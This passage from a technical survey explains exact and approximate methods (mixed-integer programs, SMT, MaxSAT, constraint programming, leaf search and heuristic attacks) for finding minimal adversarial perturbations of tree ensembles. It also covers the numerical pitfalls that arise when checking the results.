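Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with a single tree on two features and the input (0, 3). The root tests whether $x_1 < 2$. If so, the next test is $x_1 < 1$, and otherwise it is $x_2 < 1$. The variables $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ stand for $x_1 < 1$, $x_1 < 2$ and $x_2 < 1$, respectively. The weights in the L2 objective correspond to these three thresholds.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Output | Change from (0, 3) | Squared L2 size |
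|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ below 1 | −2 | none | 0 |
| 2 | $x_1$ from 1 to 2 | 1 | $x_1$ to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $x_1$ at least 2, $x_2$ below 1 | 1 or −1 | $x_1$ to 2, $x_2$ to just below 1 | 8 |
| 4 | $x_1$ at least 2, $x_2$ at least 1 | 2 | $x_1$ to 2 | 4 |

The output of leaf 3 is 1 in the figure's caption and −1 in the printed constraint. The discrepancy doesn't affect the minimum, because reaching leaf 3 requires changing both features and takes a larger perturbation than reaching leaf 2 in every norm.

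On the first feature, the squared costs of the three intervals are 0, 1 and 4, so the formula gives $4 - p_1 - 3p_2$. On the second they are 4 and 0, which gives $4p_3$. With $v_3$ for the disputed output, the whole L2 program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & 4 - p_1 - 3p_2 + 4p_3\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1 \le p_2, \qquad l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4 = 1,\\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_2 = 1-(l_3+l_4),\\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1-l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_3 \le 1-l_4,\\
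& -2l_1 + l_2 + v_3 l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

A MILP solver begins by ignoring the requirement that the $p$ variables be whole numbers. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve. Here its minimum is 2/3, with $p_1 = 1/3$, $p_2 = 1$ and $p_3 = 0$. One third of the weight is on leaf 1 and two thirds on leaf 2, so the output is exactly 0. No real input can be in two leaves at once. But dropping a requirement cannot raise the minimum, so every adversarial example has a squared size of at least 2/3.

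The solver then splits the problem on the fractional variable. If $p_1 = 1$, the constraints force all the weight onto leaf 1, so the output is −2 and this branch has no solution. If $p_1 = 0$, leaf 1 is unavailable and the optimum is 1, with $p_2 = 1$ and all the weight on leaf 2. Every variable is now a whole number, so this solution corresponds to an actual input, (1, 3). No branches remain to be searched, so the minimum squared size is 1.

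This procedure is called branch and bound. On a large ensemble it creates many branches, but it discards any branch whose linear program has an optimum no better than the best valid solution found so far. That solution gives an upper bound on the minimum, and the branches still open give a lower bound. The search ends when the two bounds meet, which proves that the solution is minimal.

Moving the first feature to 1 is also the minimum under L1 and L-infinity. The L-infinity program minimises $b$ subject to $2 - p_1 - p_2 \le b$ and $2p_3 \le b$, and its optimal value is 1. Under L0 the objective is $1 - p_1 + p_3$. Leaf 2 and leaf 4 tie under this objective because each requires changing one feature.

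The time this takes varies widely between models. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues trained boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth six to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The program found L-infinity minima for 10,000 test images in 20 minutes, or about 0.12 seconds each. On Zhang and colleagues' ten-class model, an exact solution took about six minutes per image. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a model with 1,000 trees of depth six on adversarial examples, and the solver was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core machine. They instead gave the solver a good starting solution from a faster approximate attack, stopped it after an hour and reported the best perturbation found, which is only an upper bound on the minimum.

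A solver works with numerical tolerances, so its solutions may not evade the real model. Running the model on each solution catches these failures. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) studies random forests and XGBoost models that detect attacks in network traffic records. An attack that changed one feature at a time had almost always failed to evade these models, but it tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range. It could have missed evasions that need a value in between or changes to several features at once. The exact program found 55 evasions that worked on the real models. Another 49 records remained undecided because the solver ran out of time or returned a solution that did not evade the real model.

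### Logical formulas

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and the formula can include arithmetic conditions such as $x_3 < 0.5$. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) used an SMT solver to build VeriGB, which they describe as the first tool to verify boosted trees. VeriGB encodes each leaf as a statement that all the conditions on its path hold and that the tree outputs the leaf's value. It joins the leaves of each tree with "or", then joins the trees with "and" and adds an equation for the sum of their outputs. It also adds the claim that some input within a chosen L-infinity radius gets a different class. The solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

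Each solver run tests only one radius, so finding the minimum takes a series of runs. But the formula can treat pixels as whole numbers, so an image file can store every solution. To keep the formula manageable, VeriGB deletes every leaf that lies beyond the radius before it calls the solver, and it checks each rival class in a separate parallel process.

Einziger and colleagues tested 200 MNIST training images, with a limit of ten minutes per image. With a radius of one grey level, this share of the images ran out of time:

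| Tree depth | 20 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.5% | 60% |

Depth and number of trees clearly compound each other. Timeouts also make the largest models hard to judge. At depth ten, VeriGB proved 53% of images safe with 50 trees but only 15% with 100. The share with a known adversarial example also fell, from 38.5% to 25%, so the drop in proven images reflects the solver's limits rather than the model's robustness. On photographs of traffic signs, only 1% of searches timed out, even for large models.

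MaxSAT solvers use only true-or-false variables. They satisfy every hard clause while minimising the total penalty for violated soft clauses. Raevskaya and Lehtonen applied this in 2025 to random forests, whose trees are trained independently. In the "hard-voting" version, each tree casts one vote for a class. Hard clauses encode the thresholds, the leaves and the majority vote. Soft clauses penalise moving a feature from its original side of a threshold, and the penalties add up to the L1 distance. A majority vote is easy to encode because it only requires counting, whereas boosted trees have numerical outputs that must be summed, which makes the formula much larger.

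### Searching over compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues represented the problem as a graph instead of using a general-purpose solver. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if some input reaches both. Any choice of one leaf per tree in which every pair is joined gives a possible output of the ensemble.

Checking pairs of leaves is enough because the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with an interval of allowed values on each feature. If every two of the chosen leaves' intervals on a feature overlap, the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, so any value between those ends lies in all of them. Choosing such a value for each feature gives an input that reaches every chosen leaf. Pairwise checks are not enough for conditions in general, since three can conflict even when any two are compatible. An L-infinity limit on the perturbation is also a box,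 so the same check can include it.

In the toy ensemble, the lowest leaves of the three trees are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. They add up to −0.7, but tree 2's leaf requires $x_2 \ge 0.6$ and tree 3's requires $x_2 < 0.6$, so those two leaves are incompatible. The lowest compatible choice is −0.1, −0.3 and +0.2, which adds up to −0.2 and matches the table of threshold cells.

A search can build such choices one tree at a time. It estimates the output of a partial choice by adding the outputs of the leaves chosen so far to the lowest compatible leaf output of each remaining tree, ignoring conflicts among those leaves. This estimate is never higher than the output of any complete choice that extends the partial one. If the search always extends the choice with the lowest estimate, the first complete choice it reaches is the true worst case. Veritas, the program from *Versatile Verification of Tree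 Ensembles*, runs a heuristic search on this graph.

Cascioli and colleagues ran both Veritas and the mixed-integer program on 10,000 inputs from each of ten datasets. On the boosted MNIST models, Veritas took 1.1 minutes and the program took 20. On the Higgs data, from particle physics, Veritas took 1.4 minutes and the program took 3.7 hours. But the program found the nearest adversarial example, while Veritas looked for the most confident misclassification within a fixed radius, which was 0.3 for MNIST. The exact minima reported earlier for ordinarily trained models average well below 0.1, so almost every image probably had many adversarial examples within that radius. Finding one of them is much easier than proving that no closer one exists.

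### Constraint programming, and a comparison from 2026

Constraint programming gives each variable a finite list of values and repeatedly removes values that the constraints rule out. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, 2026) used it to find counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision, such as an approved loan. Finding one is the same problem as finding a minimal adversarial example, except that the changed input must sometimes also be plausible.

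CPCF has one integer variable per feature, for the interval between thresholds that contains the new value. For a feature with $K$ thresholds, this variable has $K+1$ possible values and replaces the $K$ ordered binary variables in the MILP. Choosing a leaf restricts each feature on its path to a range of intervals. The solver looks up each interval's contribution to the distance in a table, so switching between L0, L1 and L2 only requires changing the table.

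Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF with three other exact methods: OCEAN, a MILP formulation from 2021 that shares an author with CPCF; the MaxSAT encoding, which they extended to numerical outputs; and MACE, which solves a series of satisfiability problems with the same SMT solver as VeriGB. They tested hard-voting forests, soft-voting forests (whose trees add up confidence scores) and XGBoost models on ten tabular datasets. The standard ensemble had 100 trees of depth at most five. For each dataset and type of ensemble, they ran 250 searches of up to 15 minutes each, and counted the time to build the optimisation problem as well as to solve it.

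MaxSAT was fastest on hard-voting forests, while CPCF was fastest on soft-voting forests and XGBoost models, the two kinds that add up numerical outputs. MACE came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons. CPCF and OCEAN both solved more than 99% of the standard problems to proven optimality, so they differed in speed. The table gives median times in seconds for soft-voting forests under L1.

| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN | CPCF, plausible only | OCEAN, plausible only |
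|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 11 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 27.0 |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 78.5 |
| Online news | 47 | 6.3 | 41.9 | 21.6 | 132.5 |
| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 | 43.4 | 106.7 |

In the last two columns, an outlier detector made of 100 trees must also accept the changed input. Without that requirement, CPCF was 2 to 12 times faster than OCEAN across all ten datasets. It also found good solutions earlier, which helps anyone who has to stop the search early.

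Much of CPCF's speed advantage comes from building the problem faster. The two methods' solving times were very similar on soft-voting forests and XGBoost models. The advantage matters less to someone who wants minimal perturbations for thousands of inputs to one model, because they can build most of Kantchelian and colleagues' program once and reuse it. The trees' constraints are the same for every input, and only the objective coefficients and the direction of the class constraint change.

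The results may also not carry over fully to MNIST, because the largest dataset had 57 features instead of 784 and none consisted of images. The comparison covered only L0, L1 and L2, not L-infinity. CPCF was faster than OCEAN in all three tested cases, with the largest gap under L2, where OCEAN becomes a quadratic program. Kantchelian and colleagues' formulation stays linear under L2, so that gap isn't evidence against MILP in general.

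### How time grows with the model

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured how an ensemble's size and training affect the time needed to check it. They ran Kantchelian and colleagues' program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. For random forests of 5 to 125 trees, three to nine levels deep, checking time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made checking 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

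They then trained eight kinds of ensemble on six tabular datasets and ran fixed-radius checks on each model's whole test set. These checks are usually easier than finding the minimum. Total times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds. On any one dataset, the slowest kind of model took about a hundred times as long as the fastest.

Boosted trees were the fastest to check. Ordinary random forests took about ten times as long, as did forests from two fast robust training methods, Groot and Robust RF. Models from Andriushchenko and Hein's robust boosting were the slowest boosted models to check, but they were still often faster than most forests, by up to a factor of ten. Cascioli and colleagues also found that forests took longer to check than boosted trees. On six of their ten datasets, exact search on random forests hit a six-hour limit before covering 10,000 inputs, even though they had cut these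 forests to 25 trees. Their forests were also deeper, with ten levels compared with four to six for their boosted models.

These results do not show that robust training itself makes a model harder to solve. Gerlach and colleagues tuned depth and number of trees separately for each training method, and they say it is unclear how much of the variation comes from size rather than from where the methods put their splits. The same ambiguity applies to the model that Kantchelian and colleagues couldn't solve in a day, because they had changed its training data and also raised its depth from four to six.

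Fast training can also lead to slow checking. Groot and Robust RF forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train, while robust boosting took about ten times longer to train than to check. Both times matter to a developer tuning a model for robustness, because every candidate has to be trained and checked.

A developer who is free to choose the model's shape can make exact search easier by using shallower trees. Einziger and colleagues trained several MNIST models with nearly the same accuracy, about 95.7%. With 100 trees of depth four, 44% of the images had an adversarial example within one grey level, compared with 72.5% for 18 trees of depth twenty. In this case, the shallower trees were also more robust. Very few of these searches timed out, so timeouts should have little effect on the comparison.

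### Reusing earlier searches

Adversarial examples for different inputs to the same ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. Cascioli and colleagues therefore run the search on a few hundred inputs, count how often each feature changes, and keep the ones that change most often. They use a statistical test to decide how many to keep, starting at 5% of the features and going no higher than 40%.

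For each later input, the method holds all other features at their original values and removes the branches that those values make unreachable. For example, if a person's age is fixed at 55, the input can never take the true branch of a node that tests whether age is below 50. The method removes that node and connects its parent directly to the false branch. Any adversarial example for the simplified ensemble also works on the full one, because the input reaches the same leaves in both.

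If the reduced search fails, an adversarial example that changes other features may still exist, so the "mixed" version runs the full search whenever the reduced one finds nothing or runs out of time. On the boosted MNIST models, the reduced search could change only about 11% of the pixels, yet the mixed version needed the full search for just 2.1% of the images. It cut the total time from 20 minutes to 3.6 minutes. Across the ten datasets, it made exact search on boosted models 1.6 to 5.5 times faster.

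The mixed version correctly determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, but it can overestimate the distance to the nearest one. The nearest example may change a pixel that the reduced search held fixed. If the reduced search finds a more distant example instead, the full search never runs. Cascioli and colleagues point out that the resulting average distances overestimate the model's robustness. To find the exact minimum, one can still use the reduced solution as a starting upper bound for the full program, much as Kantchelian and colleagues did with their approximate attack.

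### Which method to use

Kantchelian and colleagues' program is the natural first choice for finding the L-infinity minimum of a boosted ensemble, because it handles that norm directly and has solved ensembles of 50 trees in a fraction of a second per image. Constraint programming could probably handle this norm too, with a different objective, but Khouna and colleagues did not test this. Under L0, L1 or L2, their results support using constraint programming for boosted trees and soft-voting forests, at least on tabular data, and MaxSAT for hard-voting forests.

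SMT is slower, but it suits problems with whole-number features or unusual logical conditions. It also treats thresholds and leaf values as exact rational numbers, so its proofs, unlike a MILP solver's, don't depend on a numerical tolerance. Leaf search is better when the only goal is to check whether thousands of inputs are safe at one radius.

The methods also differ in what they provide if they run out of time. An SMT search that stops early leaves the radius it was testing undecided. MILP and constraint programming still give a lower bound on the minimum, along with any adversarial example they have found. If the size of that example's perturbation is close to the lower bound, the result is good enough for many purposes.

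## Bounding the minimum and checking a claimed one

Exact search can take minutes per image, and on large models it may not finish. It takes less computation to bound the minimum, with a proven lower bound and, as the upper bound, the size of a known change that alters the model's prediction. If the two bounds are equal, that value is the exact minimum, so only the remaining images need a solver.

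### A lower bound from one tree at a time

For a single tree, the worst output within a radius $r$ is easy to find. Start at the root, follow both branches wherever the allowed inputs fall on both sides of the threshold, and keep the worst leaf reached. Andriushchenko and Hein do this for each tree separately and add up the results:

$$\tilde H(r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} y\,f_t(x+\delta)\ \le\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} y\,F(x+\delta) = H(r).$$

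The left-hand sum lets each tree have its own worst input, whereas a real perturbation gives every tree the same input, so the sum can't exceed the true worst margin $H(r)$. If $\tilde H(r)$ is positive, $H(r)$ is positive too, and no change within the radius flips the class. If $\tilde H(r)$ is zero or negative, the image may or may not be safe. The calculation visits each leaf at most once.

It can be very loose when several trees test the same pixel. Take a pixel with value 0.5, a label of +1 and a radius of 0.15, so the pixel can go anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. Tree A outputs −0.3 below 0.4 and +0.5 otherwise. Tree B outputs −0.3 from 0.6 up and +0.5 otherwise. Each tree can reach its −0.3, so the bound is −0.6. The actual outputs are:

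| Pixel value | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The true worst margin is 0.2, because one pixel can't increase and decrease at the same time. No value of this pixel flips the class, but the bound proves safety only up to a radius of 0.1.

Treating A and B as a group fixes this. Chen and colleagues compute their lower bounds this way. They find the worst compatible choice of leaves within each group of trees, then add the resulting values across groups. Larger groups give tighter bounds, but the number of leaf combinations grows quickly with group size.

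A loose bound on the worst margin still gives the exact minimum if it has the right sign at every radius. In the toy ensemble at (0.3, 0.4), the tree-by-tree sum at radius 0.3 is −0.7, while the true worst margin is −0.2. Both first turn negative at radius 0.2, so the bound gives the exact L-infinity minimum. Like $H$, the sum never rises as the radius grows and changes only when a threshold comes into reach. Bisection over the sorted threshold distances therefore finds the largest radius that the bound can prove safe.

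Andriushchenko and Hein's printed listing accepts a sum of zero as proof of safety, but their text requires a positive sum. The text is correct because a tie counts as an error.

### An upper bound from random corners

Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack looks for a working perturbation within a fixed L-infinity radius, using only the model's output:

1. Start from the original image and record its margin.
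2. Pick each pixel with probability 0.5. Add either $2r$ or $-2r$ to each picked pixel, then clip it to within $r$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the new image if its margin is lower, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Repeat step 2.

The allowed interval is $2r$ wide, so a picked pixel always moves to one end of the interval. The attack therefore moves between corners of a high-dimensional cube, except for pixels that no accepted step has changed.

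Repeating the attack in a binary search, with a smaller radius after a success and a larger one after a failure, gives an upper bound on the minimum, namely the smallest radius that succeeded. This bound can be loose because the attack may succeed at a small radius and fail at a larger one. For example, the four-stump pixel from the section on stumps has value 0.40. If the margin is 0.4, raising the pixel to 0.45 lowers the margin by 0.5 and flips the class, so the minimum is 0.05. At radius 0.15, the attack can try only 0.25 and 0.55, which both fail because they lower the margin by just 0.2 and 0.1. At radius 0.30, the pixel reaches the stump at 0.70 and the class flips. A binary search between 0 and 0.30 would therefore fail at 0.15, search only above it and return 0.30, six times the true minimum. Trying several small radii as well would avoid this and takes little extra computation.

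The table gives the robust test error, in percent, of Andriushchenko and Hein's depth-four trees as computed by the attack, the exact method and the tree-by-tree sum. The attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the tree-by-tree sum gives an upper bound. The attack took 20 steps after each boosting round, starting from the previous round's perturbation.

| Model and data | Radius | Cube attack | Exact | Tree-by-tree |
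|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, digits 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain, digits 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 100 |
| Plain, sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 84.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Plain, diabetes | 0.05 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 61.7 |
| Robust, digits 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Robust, digits 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Robust, sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Robust, diabetes | 0.05 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

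For the robustly trained models, the two fast methods give nearly the same results, and on the diabetes data they determine the exact error without a solver. This is partly because Andriushchenko and Hein trained these models to do well on the tree-by-tree bound. For the plain model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the bound can't prove any image safe, although about a tenth of them are.

Andriushchenko and Hein argue that restricting the attack to corners rarely matters, because few decision regions would cross the inside of such a small cube without touching a corner. The results for the plain models support this less, since the attack missed about a third of the vulnerable images for the digits 1 and 5. The restriction to corners may explain those misses, or the attack may have needed more steps.

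### An upper bound from swapping leaves

Zhang and colleagues' leaf-tuple attack uses the structure of the trees. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that an input reaches in each tree, so it identifies a region where the ensemble's output is constant. The attack starts from any input of the wrong class and moves towards the original image, one leaf at a time:

1. List the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree and that some input can reach.
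2. Discard those that give the original class.
3. Find the point of each remaining region that is nearest to the original image, and move to the closest of these points. Stop if none is closer than the current one.

Wherever the current point differs from the original image, it sits on an edge of its region, and some tree's threshold forms that edge. Bringing the pixel closer requires that tree to change its leaf, so the attack only needs to consider trees that form such edges. On the ten-class MNIST model, these were about 125 of the 400 trees involved, which left an average of 368 tuples to examine per step. Updating the output for each tuple takes one subtraction and one addition, so a whole step takes about as much computation as running the model once. Attacks that only query the model typically need hundreds of runs per step. Real ensembles often use the same threshold in several trees,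 in which case the attack lets all those trees change together.

The toy ensemble shows how the search can get stuck. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.3 from the original (0.3, 0.4) in L-infinity, the trees output −0.1, +0.3 and −0.3. Moving $x_1$ any closer to its original value changes the leaf of tree 3, which raises the sum to +0.4 and restores the original class. The true minimum, 0.2 at (0.5, 0.6), also requires a different leaf in tree 2. The attack would have to pass through a state that is not adversarial to get there, so it stops at 0.3.

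Zhang and colleagues prove a limited guarantee about the point where the attack stops. They consider every single-leaf change that would bring the input closer to the original, whether or not it keeps the wrong class, and show that no valid combination of the leaves involved gives a closer adversarial example. If one did, the swap in it that most helps the attacker would already have worked alone. Closer examples that use other leaves can still exist, as in the toy ensemble. To find some of these, the attack starts from 20 random points and makes random jumps when it gets stuck.

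The next table shows the average L-infinity size found by each attack, divided by the average exact minimum. Times are per input, using 20 processor threads.

| Model | Cube attack | Leaf-tuple attack | Leaf-tuple time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ten digits | 4.0 | 2.07 | 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Plain, digits 2 or 6 | 2.2 | 1.49 | 0.22 s | 29 s |
| Plain, breast cancer | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
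| Plain, Higgs | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.04 s | 52 min |
| Robust, ten digits | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.23 s | 20 min |
| Robust, digits 2 or 6 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.28 s | 3 min |
| Robust, Fashion-MNIST | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.41 s | 74 min |

The leaf-tuple attack was 13 times faster than the MILP on the small breast-cancer model and about 87,000 times faster on the Higgs model. It came close to the optimum on most models, but the plain image models were the main exceptions. On the plain ten-digit model, a version without random jumps stopped at tuples that differed from the optimal ones in a median of 33 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reaching the optimum would typically have required changing about seven leaves at once.

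These ratios are averages, and an attack can find the exact minimum on one image and land far above it on another. Khouna and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactual explanations, where a heuristic's errors may mean that some people are advised to make much larger changes than others.

### How wide the bracket is

Zhang and colleagues also ran the lower-bound methods of Chen and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues on the same models. For the plain ten-digit model, the average sizes were:

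| Norm | Lower bound | Exact | Leaf-tuple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| L2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| L1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 |

Under L-infinity, the lower bound is close to the exact value, and most of the uncertainty comes from the attack. The lower bounds are weak under L1 and L2 because all features share one budget in these norms, but a bound that treats groups of trees separately allows the whole budget to be used on different pixels for each group. The L1 and L2 sizes of a change are never smaller than its L-infinity size, so the L-infinity bound of 0.011 applies to all three norms. The specialised L1 and L2 bounds improve on it by only 0.002 here.

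### Asking a yes-or-no question

A solver can close the gap between the lower and upper bounds faster if it doesn't have to minimise. Andriushchenko and Hein changed Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP so that it checks only whether some change within a fixed L-infinity radius flips the class. The solver can stop at the first change that does, without proving that no closer one exists. The radius also rules out every threshold beyond it, which removes many leaves before the search begins.

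The change made the computation about a hundred times faster on average. On trees of depth four for the digits 2 and 6, checking all 1,990 test images took 2.6 minutes, or about 0.08 seconds each. The full MNIST model, with ten classes and trees up to 30 levels deep, still took 5.5 days for 10,000 images in 2019, or about 48 seconds each. The tree-by-tree bound took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set and gave a robust test error of 15.8%, compared with the exact 12.5%.

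Running the faster methods first would avoid most of this work. The tree-by-tree bound proved 84.2% of the images safe. Of the rest, about 330 were safe but the bound could not prove it, and the others had a working perturbation that an attack might find. The solver is only needed for those 330 and for any vulnerable images that the attacks miss. At the solver's average speed, 330 images would take a little over four hours, though these are probably harder than average.

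Repeated yes-or-no calls can also find the minimum. For L-infinity, we can bisect over the sorted threshold distances, as for stumps. Bisection is safe here, unlike with the cube attack, because an exact "no" at one radius also rules out every smaller radius. With 15,000 thresholds, 14 calls are enough. If each call takes a hundredth of the time of a full minimisation, all 14 take about a seventh of that time. The real saving may be smaller, because radii just below the minimum are likely to be the hardest to rule out.

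The two bounds shorten the series of calls. Suppose pixels can take only whole grey levels, a lower bound rules out changes of up to two levels, and an attack succeeds at seven. The minimum must then be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and three calls are enough to find it. A "yes" also comes with an input, and if its distance is smaller than the tested radius, that distance becomes the new upper bound.

The calls share most of the program, and according to Vidal and Ferry's survey, MILP remains competitive for repeated calls like these if the number of thresholds is moderate. Under L1 and L2, distances combine changes to many features, so there are too many possible values to list. Bisection can then narrow the bracket to any chosen width, but it does not find the exact value.

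Each call can have its own time limit. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* allowed ten seconds per bound calculation in its robustness tests. If a call runs out of time, the search still bounds the minimum between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest change found to alter the prediction.

### A procedure for checking a minimum

A claimed minimum combines two claims: that this change works, and that nothing smaller does. Each needs its own test.

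1. Run the original model on the returned input, using the same library that will run the model in practice. Check that the class has changed, and recompute the size of the change from the two inputs. This confirms the upper bound.
2. Ask the yes-or-no question just inside the claimed radius. For L-infinity, the next smaller threshold distance is the best radius to test, since no new cells come into reach between it and the claimed value. A proof that the answer is "no" confirms the lower bound.
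3. Run the whole program on tiny ensembles and compare the results with brute force.
4. If the solver stopped early, read its remaining gap and report both ends.

A different kind of solver is best for the second step, because reusing the same encoding would repeat any mistake in it. A quick attack at the smaller radius is also worthwhile, since a single success refutes the claimed minimum, though failure doesn't confirm it.

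Brute force lists every threshold cell, computes the output in each, and measures the distance from the input to the nearest point with the wrong class. With three features and four thresholds on each, there are only 125 cells. The toy ensemble is a good first test because its minima from (0.3, 0.4) are known in all four norms. Later tests should use random ensembles and include both labels, several trees that split on the same feature, and thresholds just below, equal to, and just above the input's value. These tests would expose both mistakes in the printed stump method.

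The solver's gap is the difference between its best solution and its best lower bound, usually as a share of the former. If an L-infinity search stops with a solution of 0.060 and a lower bound of 0.045, the minimum is between 0.045 and 0.060, and the gap is 25%. Under L2 the program minimises the squared size, so the sizes are the square roots of the solution and the bound. A solution of 0.0036 and a bound of 0.0027 also have a gap of 25%, but the sizes are 0.060 and 0.052, only 13% apart. "Optimal" in a solver's output means that the gap fell below a preset tolerance, which may not be zero.

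A lower bound must also be no larger than the exact minimum, which must be no larger than any adversarial perturbation an attack finds. Checking this order takes no extra computation and is useful for published tables too. For the plain cod-rna model, Andriushchenko and Hein's main table lists an exact robust test error of 37.6%, but their appendix lists 37.6% for the attack and 41.6% for the exact search. The main table probably shows the attack's figure by mistake.

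### When the returned input fails

The first step of the procedure fails surprisingly often, because a minimal perturbation places pixels at thresholds, where small numerical differences matter most. A good way to find the cause is to compare the leaf each tree used, which XGBoost can output, with the leaf the solver chose. If any leaves differ, the problem is in an input value or a threshold, and if they all match, it is in the sum of the leaf values.

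*Strict inequalities* cause the first kind of failure when a program leaves out the small offset past a threshold. A changed pixel exactly equal to a threshold indicates this error. Kantchelian and colleagues included an offset of 0.0001, but their printed formula for the size of a change has the wrong sign for downward moves. It measures the distance to a point 0.0001 above the threshold instead of 0.0001 below, so it understates the size by 0.0002. Recomputing the size from the returned input would catch this.

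The *solver's tolerance* limits how small the offset can be. *PySCIPOPT-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) presents a package that turns trained models into constraints for the solver SCIP. The package can leave a gap $\epsilon$, 0 by default, around each threshold $\theta$, so that the left branch requires $x \le \theta - \epsilon/2$ and the right branch $x \ge \theta + \epsilon/2$. SCIP treats constraints as satisfied if they hold to within $10^{-6}$, so with a smaller gap it can send a pixel near the threshold down either branch, regardless of which one the real tree takes. A larger gap prevents this but removes valid inputs near the threshold. If two thresholds are less than $\epsilon$ apart, the whole cell between them disappears. The claimed minimum can then be too large even though the returned input is a valid adversarial example, and only the second or third step would reveal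 the error.

Kantchelian and colleagues' program does not use pixel values as solver variables, so the solver can still choose a narrow cell. But if the cell is narrower than 0.0001, moving the input that far past one threshold also takes it past the next, into the wrong cell. Rerunning the model on the returned input can reveal the error. Using half the cell's width as the offset prevents it.

Tolerance also affects the sum. A solver may accept a test variable of 0.000001 as 0, which lets it put a tiny weight on a leaf that the input can't reach. If this happened in each of 1,000 trees, with leaf outputs that differ by 1, the sum could shift by 0.001. The solver would then report a class change when the real margin is still slightly positive. Turner and colleagues observe that SCIP usually fixes such variables at exact whole numbers while branching, so this should be rare. Requiring the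 new class to win by a small amount, such as 0.001, rules out these false class changes but may miss a real one that wins by less.

*32-bit rounding* can erase a very small offset. XGBoost compares inputs and thresholds as 32-bit numbers, according to *TreeWalker (2026)*, which describes a program for running tree ensembles quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. An offset of 0.0000000001 is valid in a 64-bit calculation but vanishes when XGBoost rounds the input, so the returned input works in a 64-bit copy of the model and fails in XGBoost itself. The offset should be at least the gap between neighbouring numbers in the model's own format, and the solver should read thresholds exactly as the model stores them.

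XGBoost also adds leaf values in 32 bits, so each addition can introduce a rounding error, and the total can depend on the order of the trees. *TreeWalker* compared sums for 117,096 inputs with a precise reference and found that adding the same leaf values in 64 bits was more accurate than XGBoost in every case. A solver that adds precisely can therefore assign a different class than XGBoost does when the sum is very close to zero. This mismatch may also occur on some machines or software versions but not others.

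*No Soundness in the Real World (2025)* makes the same point about neural networks, that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed model. Its example is $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit. One solution is for the verifier to use the same arithmetic as the model. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles (2019)* does this with its program VoTE, which uses 32-bit numbers to match scikit-learn and CatBoost. VoTE also sums the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, because dividing each output first could round differently.

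*Rounding to 8-bit pixels* causes failures that appear only after someone saves and reloads the image. Suppose a pixel has grey level 100, or 0.3922, and the threshold is 0.3935. The minimal change is 0.0013, about a third of a grey level. Saving the image rounds the pixel back to 100, which erases the change. Rounding away from the original value gives 101, which crosses the threshold, but the change is now a full grey level, or 0.0039. In a narrow cell, the larger change can also cross the next threshold and restore the original class.

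It is safer to build grey levels into the search. In Kantchelian and colleagues' program, this means measuring each interval's distance from the original pixel value to the nearest grey level inside the interval, and excluding intervals that contain no grey level. The result is the exact minimum among images that a file can store, which may be larger than the continuous minimum.

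## Why few pixels change, and how to find the fewest

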